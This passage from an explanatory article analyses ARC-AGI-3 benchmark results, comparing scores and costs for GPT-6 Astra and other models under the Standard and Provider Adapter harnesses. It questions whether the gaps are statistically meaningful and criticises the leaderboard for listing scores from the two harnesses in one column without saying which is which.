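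ARC Prize replied that its official scores use a standard approach without provider-specific settings, which suggests that neither model kept its reasoning. The public documents don't show whether either did. ARC Prize's benchmarking guide lists configurations for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. According to the testing policy, a configuration specifies the model's name, reasoning level and token limits. Neither document records which API features each model had in July.

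### Two official harnesses

By September, ARC Prize had stopped trying to choose one score. It now tests models in both the minimal Standard harness and the Provider Adapter harness, which uses the provider's own context management. It has promised to report the results separately, with clear labels.

On 3 September, ARC Prize published the first results in both harnesses, for GPT-6 Astra. All scores and costs below are for the 55 semi-private games.

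| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

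The Provider Adapter score was higher than the Standard score at every effort level, with the gap ranging from 35.9 points at max to 80.5 at low. Changing the effort level changed the Standard score by up to 45 points, but the Provider Adapter score by only about three. Differences that small could be chance, since ARC Prize runs each test only once.

The Provider Adapter runs scored higher and cost less. Across all six effort levels, they cost about $118,000 in total, compared with about $240,000 for the Standard runs. With the adapter, the cost fell steadily as effort rose. A likely reason is that a model that thinks more before each move needs fewer moves, and so rereads its history fewer times.

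All twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 that ARC Prize's testing policy allows per run. According to a note on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the page shows only systems that cost less than this, so ARC Prize has evidently made an exception or not updated the rule. Even the cheapest run cost about $315 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

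ARC Prize also compared the two harnesses on the 167 combinations of game and reasoning level that Astra solved with both. It reports a 3.66-fold speed-up and 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. This is a useful check on OpenAI's efficiency claim because Astra finished every game in this comparison, so the saving can't come from runs that stopped early or got permanently stuck. But these are probably the easier of the 480 possible combinations (80 games at six reasoning levels), and the saving could well be different in games that Astra finished only with the adapter.

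### What Astra's results confirm

These results confirm OpenAI's main finding with a newer model and on games the public has never seen, so familiarity with the public games can't explain the improvement. They also show that the effect can be very large for a strong model that already takes good notes.

For the five reasoning effort levels at which Astra reasons privately, the results show only the joint effect of the two settings. With reasoning effort set to "none", the harness should have little or no private reasoning to retain, yet Astra's score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of that 61.5-point gain must have come from something else, and compaction is the obvious candidate.

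This still doesn't isolate the effect of compaction, because the adapter also changes the format of the conversation and, at least in the version Lencevicius tested, allows a history of 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters. Astra at "none" probably reasons in its visible replies, so its runs are most like Lencevicius's Gemini runs with summaries and notes, which recovered most of the gap between the two harnesses. The two results are consistent, and Astra's covers 55 games instead of four. But Astra's result doesn't show how much compaction adds for a model that reasons at length and can already see its old reasoning, as Sol did at max effort.

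### The latest scores

ARC Prize's results page still has no Provider Adapter result for GPT-5.6 Sol. It lists a score of 100.00% for GPT-6.2, dated 17 November. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) named GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model to reach that score.

A score of 100% means that the model finished every level of every game and, on the weighted average, at least matched the human baseline in each game. The model may still not have played perfectly, but the score can't show further improvement because ARC Prize caps each game at 100%. At max effort with the adapter, the earlier GPT-6 Astra already used fewer actions than the baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

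GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in the Provider Adapter harness and, according to Paktechstan's account of the ARC Prize results, 70.3% in the Standard harness. The table combines that account with ARC Prize's own figures. The results page lists 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the harness. Fable's Standard score is 81.2%, so the higher figure must come from the Provider Adapter.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
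|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.0% | 29.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra (best of six effort levels) | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

The order of the top models depends on the harness. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable by 2.3 points with the adapter, but Fable leads by 10.9 points in the Standard harness. If each game's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 30 points, as estimated earlier for Sol, the difference between two 55-game averages would have a standard deviation of nearly six points. By that estimate, the 2.3-point gap is too small to show which model is better, and the 10.9-point gap is stronger evidence but not conclusive.

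These scores complicate the choice of harness. The Provider Adapter is closer to how people use the models and to how ARC Prize tested humans, but four strong models now score within three points of each other in it, compared with a 31-point range in the Standard harness. Some of that range may reflect how well each model plays, and some how well it copes with losing its reasoning, so Fable may lead because it plays better or only because it takes better notes. The foundation is working on a successor, ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027.

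The Provider Adapter score is the better single measure of what a model can do, provided that ARC Prize names the settings and checks that they are general. The Standard score more narrowly measures how well a model manages with visible notes alone. It is worth publishing, especially for comparing models that can all finish the games, but a low Standard score is weak evidence that a model can't learn the games.

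Mixing scores from the two harnesses is worse than choosing either harness. The results page lists a single ARC-AGI-3 score for each release without naming the harness, despite the policy's promise of clear labels. GPT-5.6's 7.78% appears in the same column as GPT-6's 99.95%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news stories, including one of TNW's own, compared these two numbers even though the first comes from the Standard harness and the second from the Provider Adapter.

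TNW's headline overcorrects. In the Standard harness at max effort, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, an eightfold improvement without the adapter. Astra gained another 37.2 points from its best Standard run to its best Provider Adapter run. If the model is changed first, the newer model accounts for more of the jump from 7.8% to 99.9% than the harness does. If the harness is changed first, it might get more of the credit, but we can't calculate that because ARC Prize never published Sol's score with the adapter.
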